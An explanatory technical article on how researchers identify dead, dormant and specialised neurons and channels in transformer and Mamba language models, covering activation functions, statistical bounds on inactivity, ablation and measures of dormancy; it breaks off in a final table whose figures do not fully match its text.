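# Inactive and specialised units in language models, and whether the criteria for finding them transfer across architectures

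## Transformers, state-space models and the units inside them

A language model is a neural network that receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It has a few kinds of layer, repeated dozens of times, and each layer contains many parallel parts that do the same kind of calculation with different learned numbers. Most language models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on all earlier ones. State-space models (SSMs), of which Mamba is the best known, replace attention with a fixed-size state that they carry from one token to the next and update at every step.

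Some parts of a transformer never respond to any text that researchers try, and others respond only to one word, position or task. A unit here is any part that an experimenter counts and tests as one thing. A dead unit never activates on a large and varied body of text. A dormant unit's activation stays below a small stated threshold but is not exactly zero. A specialised unit responds to, or matters for, a narrow class of inputs.

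Counting inactive and specialised units can help researchers explain how a model works. If a unit responds to a single word, they can describe a small piece of the model's working in plain terms, but if most units in a layer do nothing, the layer needs a different explanation. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found layers in OPT-66b, an openly released transformer, where over 70% of the neurons never activated on their test data. These counts can also guide pruning, the deletion of weights or whole units to save memory and computation. Truly dead units can be deleted safely, but deleting a unit wrongly classed as dead may do considerable damage, which will show up only on the rare text that the unit helped process.

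Editing and steering also depend on knowing where a model holds information. Editing changes a model's weights, for instance to alter one stored fact. Steering adds something to the model's internal activity while it runs. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, steered a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model using methods first developed for transformers. Adding a vector to the activity passed between layers had a moderate effect, changing the probability of a targeted kind of answer by at most 0.15. They could also steer the model through its recurrent state, which transformers do not have.

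A criterion for dead or specialised units may run on a new architecture, such as Mamba, without measuring the property it measured in the original one. Even if it does measure the same property, the findings may differ. To tell these cases apart, one has to know what each kind of layer computes.

### One transformer layer

A transformer represents each token as a vector of d numbers, where d is 768 in a small model. Every layer adds to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as making two updates to the stream, first from an attention block and then from a feed-forward block. In modern models, a normalisation step rescales the vector before it enters each block.

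The attention block contains several heads. For the token at position i, a head compares that token with every token j up to and including i, which gives a score for each pair. A softmax function turns the scores into weights a_ij that are positive and sum to 1. The head then multiplies each earlier vector x_j by two learned matrices and takes the weighted sum:

head output at i = Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V W_O

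A head's attention weights sum to 1, so they cannot all be zero. An idle head therefore has to be identified by other signs, such as placing nearly all its weight on an uninformative token or adding a vector too short to matter.

The feed-forward block treats each token separately. A matrix W_in maps the d numbers to a wider hidden layer, often four times as wide, a simple nonlinear function g acts on each hidden value, and a second matrix W_out maps the result back to width d. A neuron is one coordinate of that hidden layer, after g. Matrix multiplication is only a compact way of writing a sum, so the output of the block is also

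FFN(x) = n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + … + n_m w_m

where n_u is the activation of neuron u on the present token and w_u is row u of W_out, a vector that training has fixed. Each neuron thus adds its own vector to the residual stream, longer or shorter according to its activation. A neuron whose activation is exactly zero adds nothing.

Ferrando and colleagues explain why neurons are better objects of study than the coordinates of the residual stream. Suppose the block had no function g and computed only x W_1 W_2. One could then rotate the hidden layer by any rotation matrix O and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output, since x W_1 O O⁻¹ W_2 = x W_1 W_2. The individual hidden coordinates would therefore mean nothing in particular. Because g acts on each coordinate separately, such a rotation would generally change the output, and training then tends to align meaningful features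 with single neurons, though many neurons still respond to several unrelated things.

The network's last matrix converts the residual stream into a score for each word in the vocabulary. Apart from the final normalisation, this conversion is linear, so every head and neuron contributes directly to the scores. Each also affects them indirectly, because later layers take its output as input. This indirect effect can be larger than the direct one, so a neuron's importance can't be worked out from w_u alone.

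### Activation functions and what counts as zero

Whether "inactive" has an exact meaning depends on the activation function g. The OPT models use ReLU, which returns max(0, v), so every negative input becomes exactly zero. GELU returns v Φ(v), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Swish (also known as SiLU) returns v σ(v), where σ is the logistic function. Both functions are smooth at zero, dip slightly below zero for negative inputs, and approach zero again as the input becomes more negative. Their minimum values are about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for Swish. A neuron with either function almost never outputs exactly zero.

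The difference between ReLU and GELU can matter even in a tiny block. For example, a block might have three neurons whose inputs to g are 2, −0.5 and 0.3, and whose output vectors are (1, 0), (0, 4) and (−1, 2). With ReLU, the activations are 2, 0 and 0.3, and the block adds (1.7, 0.6) to the residual stream. With GELU, they are 1.95, −0.15 and 0.19, and the block adds (1.77, −0.25). The second neuron contributes nothing under ReLU, but under GELU it reverses the sign of the second coordinate, because its output vector is the longest of the three even though its activation is the smallest in magnitude.

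Recent models mostly use gated blocks, where two numbers determine each neuron's contribution. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed several, among them SwiGLU:

FFN(x) = (Swish(x W) ⊗ x V) W_2

The symbol ⊗ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls W, V and W_2 the gate, up and down projections. The product of a neuron's gate and up values now multiplies its output vector. If the input to the gate is −0.5, Swish returns −0.19; with an up value of 3 the neuron contributes −0.57 times its output vector, and with an up value of 0.1 it contributes −0.02 times that vector. Someone who recorded only the gate value would measure the same activity in both cases.

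Shazeer compared the variants in a 12-layer encoder-decoder transformer of width 768. A gated block has three matrices instead of the usual two, so he cut its hidden layer from 3,072 to 2,048 neurons to keep the parameter count equal. After 524,288 training steps, the held-out loss was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. He offered no explanation for the gain, crediting it to "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU. A count of inactive neurons in those models therefore needs a threshold, and their layers may have a third fewer neurons than those of an ungated model of the same size.

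### One Mamba layer

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) builds its model from a single kind of layer. Each layer takes the token's residual-stream vector, of width d, and processes it as follows.

1. Two matrices map the vector to two wider ones, x and z, each with 2d coordinates. Each coordinate of x, followed along the text, is a channel.
2. A short convolution mixes the current value of each channel with its own values at the last few tokens, and SiLU acts on the result.
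3. From that result the layer computes a step size Δ_t and two vectors, B_t and C_t.
4. Every channel runs a recurrence over its own small state and produces an output y_t.
5. The layer multiplies y_t by SiLU(z_t), the multiplicative gate.
6. An output matrix maps the gated channels back to width d, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

Information passes between tokens only in the convolution and the recurrence. For one channel, the recurrence is

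h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_(t−1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the channel's input after the convolution and h_t is its state, a list of N numbers. A holds N negative numbers that stay fixed after training, while Δ_t, B_t and C_t depend on the current token, which is why Gu and Dao call the model selective. exp(Δ_t A) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state survives. Δ_t B_t sets how strongly the new input enters the state, and C_t sets how the state contributes to the output. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, point out that the N state coordinates do not affect one another within the recurrence, because A is diagonal. Each coordinate can therefore be followed separately.

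Suppose a channel receives three tokens. It has a single state coordinate, which starts at 0, and A = −1, B = 1 and C = 1 for all three tokens.

| Token | Input x_t | Step size Δ_t | Share of old state kept | Carried over | Newly written | State h_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.368 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 1.980 | 0.050 | 2.030 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.275 | −2 | −1.725 |

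The second token has the largest input but adds almost nothing to the state, because its step size Δ is tiny. The third has the smallest input but a large Δ, so it nearly erases what came before. In general, a larger Δ erases more of the earlier state. The final state is the sum of 0.268 from the first token, 0.007 from the second and −2 from the third. Ali and colleagues compute such token-to-token weights for whole texts and treat them as a hidden attention matrix.

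Ali and colleagues use the short form Δ_t B_t for the strength of writing, as above. Gu and Dao also give an exact rule, under which the factor in this example would be 1 − exp(−Δ_t), so that the update becomes a weighted average of the old state and the new input. The two rules give nearly the same value when Δ is 0.01, but when Δ is 2 the short form gives 2 and the exact rule gives 0.865. Anyone comparing writing strengths between two implementations should first check which rule each one uses.

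The gate then multiplies the channel's output by SiLU(z_3). If z_3 is −4, SiLU(z_3) is −0.072, and the output shrinks from −1.725 to 0.124. If C_3 were 0, the output at this token would be 0, but the state would remain and could affect later outputs. So at this token the channel looks very active when measured by its step size or state, but nearly inactive when measured by what it adds to the residual stream.

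A Mamba layer has no separate feed-forward block, because Gu and Dao combined the two blocks of a transformer layer into one. They describe the result as a SwiGLU block with a convolution and an SSM added to one of its branches. Two Mamba layers hold about as many parameters as one transformer layer, so Mamba-130M, the smallest released model, has 24 layers of width 768 where a comparable transformer has 12. Each Mamba layer has 1,536 channels, and the total of 36,864 equals the number of neurons in 12 ungated feed-forward blocks of 3,072 neurons each. Channels also contribute to a layer's output much as neurons do, since each adds its gated output times a fixed row of the output matrix. But unlike a feed-forward neuron, which depends only on the current token's vector, a channel also depends on what its state has kept from earlier tokens.

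Some models built on Mamba have ordinary neurons. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model in which 32 SSM layers alternate with 32 gated feed-forward layers, and another with 58 SSM layers and 6 attention layers. The feed-forward layers made prediction slightly worse, while the attention layers improved it. A model's name is therefore not a reliable guide to which units there are to count.

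### From channels to heads in Mamba-2

The same paper introduced Mamba-2, which groups channels into heads, usually of 64 or 128 channels, and gives each head a single Δ and a single decay rate. In Mamba-1, every channel has its own Δ and set of decay rates A, while all channels in a layer share B and C. Sharing Δ and the decay rate within a head lets Mamba-2 use faster matrix operations but makes it somewhat less flexible.

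In Mamba-1, the starting values of A are −1, −2, −3 and so on along the state. With Δ = 0.1, the first coordinate keeps 90% of its content at each step and the sixteenth keeps 20%, so one channel can hold both long and short memories. A Mamba-2 head loses this range because all coordinates of all its channels share one value of A, and so decay at the same rate at a given token. The channels' outputs can still differ a good deal, because they receive different inputs and pass through different gates.

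Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, who looked for specialised units in both versions, accordingly took the channel as their unit in Mamba-1 and the head in Mamba-2. The numbers of units are far apart:

| Model | Layers | Units with their own Δ, per layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 130M | 24 | 1,536 channels | 36,864 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 64 | 5,120 channels | 327,680 |
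| Mamba-2 130M | 24 | 24 heads | 576 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 64 | 80 heads | 5,120 |

The large Mamba and Mamba-2 models have the same number of channels, but Mamba-2 groups them into heads of 64. Five per cent of the units in a layer is 256 channels in Mamba and 4 heads in Mamba-2, so a lower percentage in Mamba-2 may only reflect its larger units.

Mamba-2 also normalises the gated channels just before the output matrix, which Dao and Gu found to help stability in larger models. The normaliser divides each group of channels by a measure of their joint size, so the channels do not contribute independently to the output sum. Setting one large channel to zero enlarges the others in its group, so an experiment that removes the channel before the normaliser measures the combined effect of losing that channel and enlarging the others.

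### Ablation, nats and learned directions

Ablation is the standard way to find out whether a model depends on a unit. The experimenter runs the model on some text, runs it again with the unit's activation replaced by zero, its average or some other value, and compares the outputs. Zero is the natural choice for a ReLU neuron because the neuron outputs zero whenever it is inactive. Other units may never take the value zero on real text, and setting an input to zero may not switch a unit off. For example, Jiang and Zhang include an intervention on Mamba-2 that zeroes the input used to compute the step size. The model then adds a learned offset to that input and applies a function that returns only positive numbers, so the head keeps writing into its state at a constant default strength. Removing any large set of units does some harm, so they also ablate equally large random sets of other units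 and report the difference.

They measure the harm as a rise in loss. The loss on a token, in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A rise of 1 nat divides that probability by about 2.7. For scale, Dao and Gu report a perplexity of 6.09 for Mamba-2 2.7B on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so this corresponds to 1.81 nats per token, or a typical probability of 16% for the right token. One more nat would lower that to 6%. The choice of tokens to average over also matters, because a rise of 3 nats on the first few tokens of a document may barely change the average over a thousand tokens.

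Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for units that are not individual coordinates of the model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction is an SAE latent. Most latents are exactly zero on a given token, which restores the clear definition of inactivity that was lost with GELU and SwiGLU. However, these zeros are a property of the autoencoder, so a latent that never activates may result from a failure in training the autoencoder rather than from anything in the language model.

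### Response and dependence

Recording activations shows how much a unit responds to an input, but measuring how much the model's output depends on the unit requires an intervention. In the three-neuron example above, the neuron with the weakest response had the longest output vector, and with GELU it changed the sign of a coordinate. Conversely, a neuron may fire strongly on every comma, yet removing it may leave the prediction unchanged because later layers don't use its output or other neurons compensate. "Specialised" can mean either that a unit responds to a narrow range of inputs or that the model's output depends on it only for such a range, so the term needs a qualifier each time.

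In Mamba, whether a unit that responds strongly to an input also appears important can depend on where the experimenter intervenes. Jiang and Zhang identified heads in Mamba-2 whose step size rises sharply at the marker that opens a text. Disturbing the step size changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the output of the same heads changed it by between 1.5 and 7.3 nats. The step size was a fair guide to which heads respond to the marker, but an experimenter who intervened only on it would have concluded that these heads hardly matter.

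## Testing whether a neuron is dead

The simplest test for dead neurons is to run the model over a large body of text and list every neuron whose activation is zero throughout. Voita and colleagues did this for OPT, a family of transformers that Meta released in sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Anyone with a single GPU can repeat the test. Interpreting the list is harder, because a neuron's activation may stay at zero for any of several reasons.

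### The test on OPT

OPT suits the test because its neurons use ReLU, so the experimenter has no threshold to choose.

Voita and colleagues gathered over 20 million tokens, partly from held-out portions of OPT's training data. Their sources included Wikipedia, mathematics exercises, Reddit, program code, European Parliament proceedings, court opinions and medical abstracts. They ran only forward passes through each model, loading one layer at a time onto the GPU, and recorded just whether each neuron was active.

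A fuller record takes little storage. The 66B model has about 2.4 million neurons, so storing each one's number of activations and highest input to ReLU would take roughly 20 megabytes. Both numbers help the experimenter interpret a neuron's inactivity later.

Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons were active on fewer tokens. In some layers of the 66B model, over 70% of neurons were dead. All of this happened in the first half of the network, while the second half had essentially no dead neurons. The living neurons were least often active in the layers with the most dead neurons.

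Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly handle shallow patterns, such as single words and short phrases. The number of these patterns is limited, so a large model has enough neurons to give many of them their own. Later layers handle a much wider range of meanings, which have to share neurons. This explains rarely active neurons well, and many living neurons in early layers do respond to just a few tokens. The explanation is less convincing for neurons that can never be active, since they aren't dedicated to any pattern.

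The 350M model is an exception, with no dead neurons. Voita and colleagues point out that it applies normalisation after each attention and feed-forward block, while the other OPT models apply it before. That may well be the cause, but the evidence comes from a single model. A proper test would train two models that differ only in where they normalise.

### What 20 million tokens of silence prove

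Suppose a neuron is active on a share p of all tokens, and the tokens are independent draws. The probability of seeing no activity in N tokens is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With N = 20 million, the 95% upper bound is about one activation per 6.7 million tokens. If the neuron were active more often than that, the test would very probably have recorded at least one activation.

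A neuron at the upper bound would still be active about 27,000 times over OPT's 180 billion training tokens. The test can't distinguish such a neuron from one that is never active.

The bound also applies to one neuron chosen in advance, but each layer of the 66B model has 36,864. If every neuron in a layer had an activation rate of exactly 1.5 in 10 million, about 1,840 would still show no activity by chance. Replacing the 3 with ln(36,864/0.05), or about 13.5, gives a bound that holds for every neuron in the layer at once with 95% confidence. This raises the limit to 6.8 in 10 million.

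Correlation between tokens weakens the bound further. A neuron that responds to beekeeping vocabulary may be active ten times in one article about bees and never in the next thousand articles. If the 20 million tokens come as 9,766 passages of 2,048 tokens each, it is safer to treat the passages as the independent draws. The rule then allows the neuron to be active in up to 3 out of 9,766 passages. With ten activations in each of those passages, its rate could be 1.5 per million tokens, ten times the original bound.

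The largest problem is usually coverage, because the bound doesn't apply to kinds of text that the corpus lacks. For example, a neuron might be active on 1% of Thai tokens and on nothing else. If one token in a million is Thai, a corpus of 20 million tokens contains about 20 Thai tokens, and the expected number of activations is 0.2. The neuron therefore has about an 82% chance of looking dead. Adding 10,000 Thai tokens would produce around a hundred activations, so a small sample from a missing domain can be more useful than millions of extra tokens from Wikipedia.

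*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) describes neurons in Llama-based models that are active mainly for one or two languages. The method selects about 400 per language by design, so that figure isn't an estimate of how many exist. Such neurons are a reason to include every language the model can handle, natural or programming, when testing whether a neuron is dead.

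How the experimenter prepares the text also affects which neurons look dead. Voita and colleagues found neurons that are active only at the first few positions of a text, whatever it is about. These neurons will look dead if the experimenter drops the start of each passage. The marker that opens a text accounts for most of the activity of many neurons, so a report of dead neurons should also state whether the count included that marker.

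One check that takes little compute is to repeat the test on fresh text and count how many of the "dead" neurons become active. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for SAE latents and calls the share of dead latents that become active in the next window the recovery rate. It uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens because counts from single batches often mark rare features as dead. The autoencoder in that study keeps training between windows, so some recoveries may reflect changed weights. A finished language model has fixed weights, so any neuron that recovers was wrongly labelled dead. If 1,000 neurons were silent on the first 20 million tokens and 40 of them are active on the next 20 million, at least 4% of the original list was wrong.

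### Can the neuron be active at all?

Running a model on more text can show that a neuron is alive, but it cannot show that a neuron is dead. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons they call dead may be unable to activate, or may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their corpus, and they do not settle which. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) uses the stricter definition, under which a neuron is dead only if it is inactive on every possible input.

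In some cases the weights alone can settle this. Let z be the number that enters ReLU, so that the neuron is active when z is above zero. In most OPT models, the feed-forward block receives a vector that a normalisation step has just rescaled. This step subtracts the mean of the d coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, which gives a vector u of length at most √d. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. So

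z = v · u + c ≤ √d ‖v‖ + c

The vector v is the neuron's input weights times the gains, ‖v‖ is its length, and c is the neuron's bias plus the effect of the shift. If √d ‖v‖ + c is zero or less, no text can activate the neuron.

For example, if d is 768 and ‖v‖ is 0.5, then √d ‖v‖ is 13.9. A neuron with c = −15 can never get above −1.1, so it is dead. With c = −3 the limit is 10.9, so the neuron may or may not be dead. The bound is loose because it allows u to point exactly along v, while vectors from real text may never come near that direction. Subtracting the mean of v's coordinates from each coordinate first tightens the bound slightly. This is valid because the coordinates of u sum to zero.

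If the bound doesn't settle whether a neuron is dead, one can search for an input that activates it. A good starting point is the passage where z came closest to zero, which is one reason to record the highest z during the main test. The search then swaps tokens one at a time, keeping any change that raises z. Gradients can help choose which swaps to try, but they must be gradients of z rather than of the ReLU output, whose gradient is zero wherever the neuron is inactive.

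A successful search proves that the neuron can be active. But if the activating text is gibberish, the neuron may still be inactive on everything people write, and deleting it would probably do no harm in ordinary use. A failed search proves little, because a better one might have succeeded. The status of many neurons will probably remain unclear after both steps, and the accurate description for them is "never observed active", reported with the size and make-up of the corpus.

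### Inactive on one token or on a whole corpus

Papers also use "inactive" for neurons that don't activate on a single token or a single task, which is a much weaker condition. A neuron that is active on one token in a thousand has about a 90% chance of staying inactive through a 100-token prompt, but over 20 million tokens it would be active about 20,000 times.

Most neurons are inactive on any given token. In *Revealing the Parallel Multilingual Learning within Large Language Models*, Mu, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that about 27% of the neurons in Qwen-14B were active on an average generated token. Qwen doesn't use ReLU, so they counted a neuron as active when its activation function returned a positive number. The inactive neurons differ from one token to the next, so this figure can't be used to estimate how many are dead.

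Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, tested whether inactive neurons stay inactive. They gave BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual transformer, the same questions in ten languages and measured activations at the last token of each prompt. They called a neuron non-activated on a question if its activation was zero or negative in all ten versions. On a task that tests factual knowledge, fewer than 10% of these neurons stayed inactive across all the questions. When they measured every token of an input instead of only the last, fewer than 0.8% stayed inactive throughout. The last tokens of similar prompts have a lot in common, which may be why more neurons stay inactive across them than across the varied tokens of one sentence. Wang and colleagues conclude that pruning based on inactivity requires caution.

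*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) measures inactivity in one model both per token and over a whole training step. The model is a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer with gated ReLU blocks, trained with a penalty on the size of the activations that pushes them towards zero. On an average token, 29 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were active, so 99.5% were inactive. But just over 30% of neurons were inactive for a whole training step of about a million tokens.

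### Counts in newer models

That 30% was measured on about a twentieth as much text as Voita and colleagues used. By the rule of three, a neuron that is inactive for a million tokens may still activate up to three times per million. Some of the neurons that Cetin and colleagues call permanently inactive may therefore just activate rarely. The penalty also makes their model unusual, so the figure isn't a guide to ordinary models.

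Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, examined two released models that don't use this penalty. Rnj-1, from Essential AI, has 8.3 billion parameters. Laguna-XS.2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its first layer is an ordinary feed-forward block, but most of its feed-forward layers consist of many small blocks, and each token uses only a few of them. Because Rnj-1's gated blocks use GELU, Dewulf and colleagues could not simply count zeros there. They called a neuron dead if its activations were very small compared with those of its layer and its input weights also received almost no gradient.

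| Model | Text | Criterion | Dead neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66b | Over 20 million tokens | Activation always zero | Over 70% in some early layers |
| 1.5B model with activation penalty | About 1 million tokens | Activation always zero | Over 30%, averaged over layers |
| Rnj-1 | Four datasets, tested separately | Tiny activation and gradient | 1.1% of all neurons, mostly in early layers |
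| Laguna-XS.2, first layer | Four datasets, tested separately | Tiny activation and gradient | 28.6% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the criteria and the amounts of text differ. But the dead neurons in Rnj-1 are in the early layers, as they are in OPT. Beyond layer ten, fewer than 0.1% of each layer's neurons were dead.

Dewulf and colleagues tested Rnj-1 on four datasets, covering educational web pages, general web text, code and mathematics, and found between 5,626 and 5,633 dead neurons on each. About 99.8% of these were dead on all four. A neuron that responds only to code or only to mathematics would not be dead on all four, so specialisation by domain explains almost none of the count. Some of these neurons may still respond to something all four datasets lack, such as a rare language, and Dewulf and colleagues call the analysis preliminary.

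### How neurons die in training

The classic cause of dead neurons is that ReLU is flat below zero. On any token where a neuron is inactive, a small change to its input weights changes neither its output nor the loss, so training makes no correction. If one large update pushes z below zero on all the training text, the corrections stop and the neuron usually stays dead. Researchers call this the dying ReLU problem. A dead neuron can still recover if earlier layers change its input enough.

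A network can also be dead from the start. If the weights are random and symmetric around zero and there are no biases, each neuron is inactive on a given input with probability one half. A layer of m neurons is therefore entirely inactive with probability 2^−m, and the signal survives k layers with probability (1 − 2^−m)^k. With three neurons per layer and 20 layers, this is about 7%. *A Weight Initialization Based on the Linear Product Structure for Neural Networks* (2021) gives the general result that the probability of a ReLU network being born dead approaches 1 as depth grows and 0 as width grows. Transformer layers are thousands of neurons wide, and the residual stream carries the signal past any inactive block, so initialisation alone is unlikely to explain OPT's dead neurons.

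A penalty on activations constantly pushes them towards zero. In the models of Cetin and colleagues, the share of dead neurons passed 30% within about the first 1,000 training steps. They nearly eliminated dead neurons by adding a little random noise, after every step, to the gate weights of neurons whose gate inputs were always negative. Reviving the neurons raised average accuracy on seven tasks only from 46.2% to 46.6% and didn't improve the loss, so at this scale the dead neurons seem to have been mostly spare capacity.

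The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can be another cause. Dewulf and colleagues studied Muon, which several recent large models use. Muon takes a running average of the gradients for a whole weight matrix and sets all its singular values to 1, so that the update is equally strong in every direction the matrix can act on. In the matrices that feed a wide hidden layer, each row belongs to one neuron, and nothing forces the rows of the update to be equally long. If g is the length of a neuron's row in the averaged gradient and σ is the smallest singular value of that matrix, then

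squared length of the neuron's update ≤ (g/σ)²

In a layer with four times as many neurons as inputs, the average squared length is 0.25. For a neuron with g = 0.01 in a matrix with σ = 0.5, it is at most 0.0004, less than 1/500 of the average. The neuron therefore learns slowly, contributes little to the output, and keeps receiving small gradients.

Dewulf and colleagues tested this account by training models of 340 million parameters. Under Muon, the neurons split into a group with normal updates and a group with updates near zero. When they rescaled the rows to equal length, the second group disappeared and the validation loss fell from 2.591 to 2.561. The rescaling changes the updates of all neurons, so the lower loss may not come only from the neurons in the second group. Laguna-XS.2 provides separate support. The small blocks in its later layers have fewer neurons than inputs, so Muon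 automatically gives every row the same length, and Dewulf and colleagues found no dead neurons there.

Muon can't have caused the dead neurons in OPT, which Meta released two years before Muon appeared. The 350M model makes the placement of normalisation a plausible factor, but the OPT counts alone can't show whether the neurons died during training or still respond to something rare.

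## Measuring inactivity when activations are never exactly zero

Neurons with GELU or SwiGLU almost never output exactly zero, so the experimenter has to choose a quantity to measure and a threshold below which a unit counts as dormant. Both choices can greatly affect the result, and some common measures change when the weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the model's output unchanged.

### Five measures of activity

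Let a_i(t) be the activation of neuron i on token t. In a gated block, this is the product of the neuron's gate and up values. Let w_i be the neuron's output vector, T the number of tokens and H the number of neurons in the layer. The main options are:

mean magnitude: m_i = (1/T) Σ_t |a_i(t)|

dormancy score: s_i = m_i / [(1/H) Σ_k m_k]

firing frequency: f_i = share of tokens on which |a_i(t)| > c

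output contribution: r_i = m_i ‖w_i‖

loss change on removal: ΔL_i = L(model without neuron i) − L(full model)

The simplest measure of inactivity is a neuron's mean activation magnitude. *SelectInfer* (Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues, 2026) ranks the neurons in each layer of small Llama and Qwen models by the sum of |a_i(t)| over tokens, then loads the top 70% onto a device with 8 GB of memory. The number left out reflects the memory available, so it can't serve as a count of inactive neurons. Choosing neurons by this ranking did work better than choosing them at random. When an earlier method, CoreInfer, was run on the selected neurons, Llama3.2-3B answered 11.6% of the questions in a reading test exactly right, against 0.3% with randomly chosen neurons. The gap was much smaller for Qwen2.5-3B, at 35.7% against 29.7%.

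The dormancy score divides a neuron's mean activation magnitude by the average for its layer, because typical activations differ between layers. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues introduced it in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a study of networks that learn to play video games from rewards. They call a neuron τ-dormant if its score is at most τ, and they used values of τ from 0 to 0.1. Their formula makes the scores in a layer average 1, but they describe the scores as summing to 1. Anyone who makes the scores sum to 1 and keeps τ = 0.1 will wrongly label almost every neuron in a wide layer as dormant, because at most nine neurons in a layer can exceed the threshold.

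Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during reinforcement learning. They traced this mainly to moving targets, which depend partly on the network's own estimates. When they trained a network to classify images with fixed labels, the share fell, and when they shuffled the labels during training, it jumped at each shuffle. A language model learning to predict a fixed body of text has no such moving targets, so its share of dormant neurons may not rise in the same way, even though the same score can be used to measure it.

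Deleting dormant neurons during training had no effect on the agent's performance. The experiment used τ = 0, so the deleted neurons were outputting exactly zero and removing them could have no immediate effect. The result shows that these neurons would not have become useful later, but it is not evidence that a neuron with a score of 0.08 can be removed without affecting performance.

Dividing by the layer average hides layers in which every neuron is nearly silent, because their scores still average 1. One neuron with very large activations can also make all the others in its layer look dormant. If 999 neurons have a mean magnitude of 0.1 and one has 1,000, the layer average is 1.1 and the 999 all score 0.09. Dividing by the layer's median would avoid this second problem.

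Both measures use a mean, which hides how activity is spread over tokens. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 10 on one token in 10,000 and zero otherwise, while neuron B has an activation of 0.001 on every token. Their mean magnitudes are the same, but with a cut-off of c = 0.1, A has a firing frequency of 1 in 10,000 and B has a firing frequency of 0. Neuron A may well respond to a rare word, and any threshold on the mean magnitude that excludes B will also exclude A. Each neuron's largest activation is therefore worth recording as well as its mean.

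Output contribution accounts for the length of a neuron's output vector, since the same activation has more effect through a longer vector. But it measures only the length of what the neuron adds to the residual stream. A contribution of length 0.5 matters more in a stream of length 10 than in one of length 1,000, because the next block normalises the stream before using it. Two neurons with large contributions in opposite directions may also cancel each other out.

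Removing a unit and measuring the effect comes closest to answering what most experimenters want to know, but the result depends on the value that replaces the unit's activation. A neuron that outputs 2 on every token is very active by every measure of size, but it carries no information about the text because it adds the same vector each time. Replacing its activation with zero may do serious damage, while replacing it with its average changes nothing.

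Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, build removal into the definition of activity. They count a neuron as activated by a text x if

‖LLM(x) − LLM without the neuron (x)‖ ≥ σ

where LLM(x) is the model's output embedding. "Neuron" there means any row or column of a weight matrix, including those in attention. To count as related to a language, a neuron has to pass this test on every text in that language, and often fewer than 1% do. The other 99% are not dormant in any useful sense, since a neuron that matters for half of all sentences also fails. As a control, Chen and colleagues deactivated equally many random neurons and found that perplexity barely changed. But these random sets were well under 1% of the model, so the control does not show that the unselected neurons could all go together.

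Small individual effects can add up. If removing any one of 10,000 neurons raises the loss by 0.0002 nats and the effects are additive, removing all of them raises it by 2 nats. Removing neurons one at a time also takes a lot of compute, since a model with 36,864 neurons needs 36,864 extra runs over the text. A reasonable compromise is to rank the neurons by output contribution first, then remove the lowest-ranked ones, both singly and as a group.

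### The rescaling test

In a gated block, the vector that one neuron adds to the residual stream is

Swish(x · g) (x · u) w

where g and u are the neuron's gate and up weights and w is its output vector. Suppose someone multiplies u by a number k and divides w by k. The two changes cancel, so the neuron adds exactly the same vector on every possible input and the model's predictions stay the same. The neuron's activation, however, is now k times as large. A measure of inactivity should give the same answer for both versions of the model.

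For example, suppose the gate input is 1, the up value is 0.4 and w has length 3. Swish returns 0.731, so the activation is 0.292 and the contribution has length 0.877. With k = 0.1, the activation falls to 0.029 and the length of w rises to 30, so the contribution does not change. An experimenter who calls activations below 0.1 inactive would count the neuron as active in the first version and inactive in the second.

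Another problem with the dormancy score is that rescaling one neuron changes the scores of all the others in its layer. The table shows a layer of four neurons before and after rescaling neuron A with k = 10. The last column shows each neuron's output contribution divided by the layer's average contribution.

| Neuron | Mean magnitude | Length of output vector | Dormancy score | Dormancy score after rescaling A | Contribution score, before and after |
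|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.64 | 1.28 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.27 | 1.92 |
| C | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
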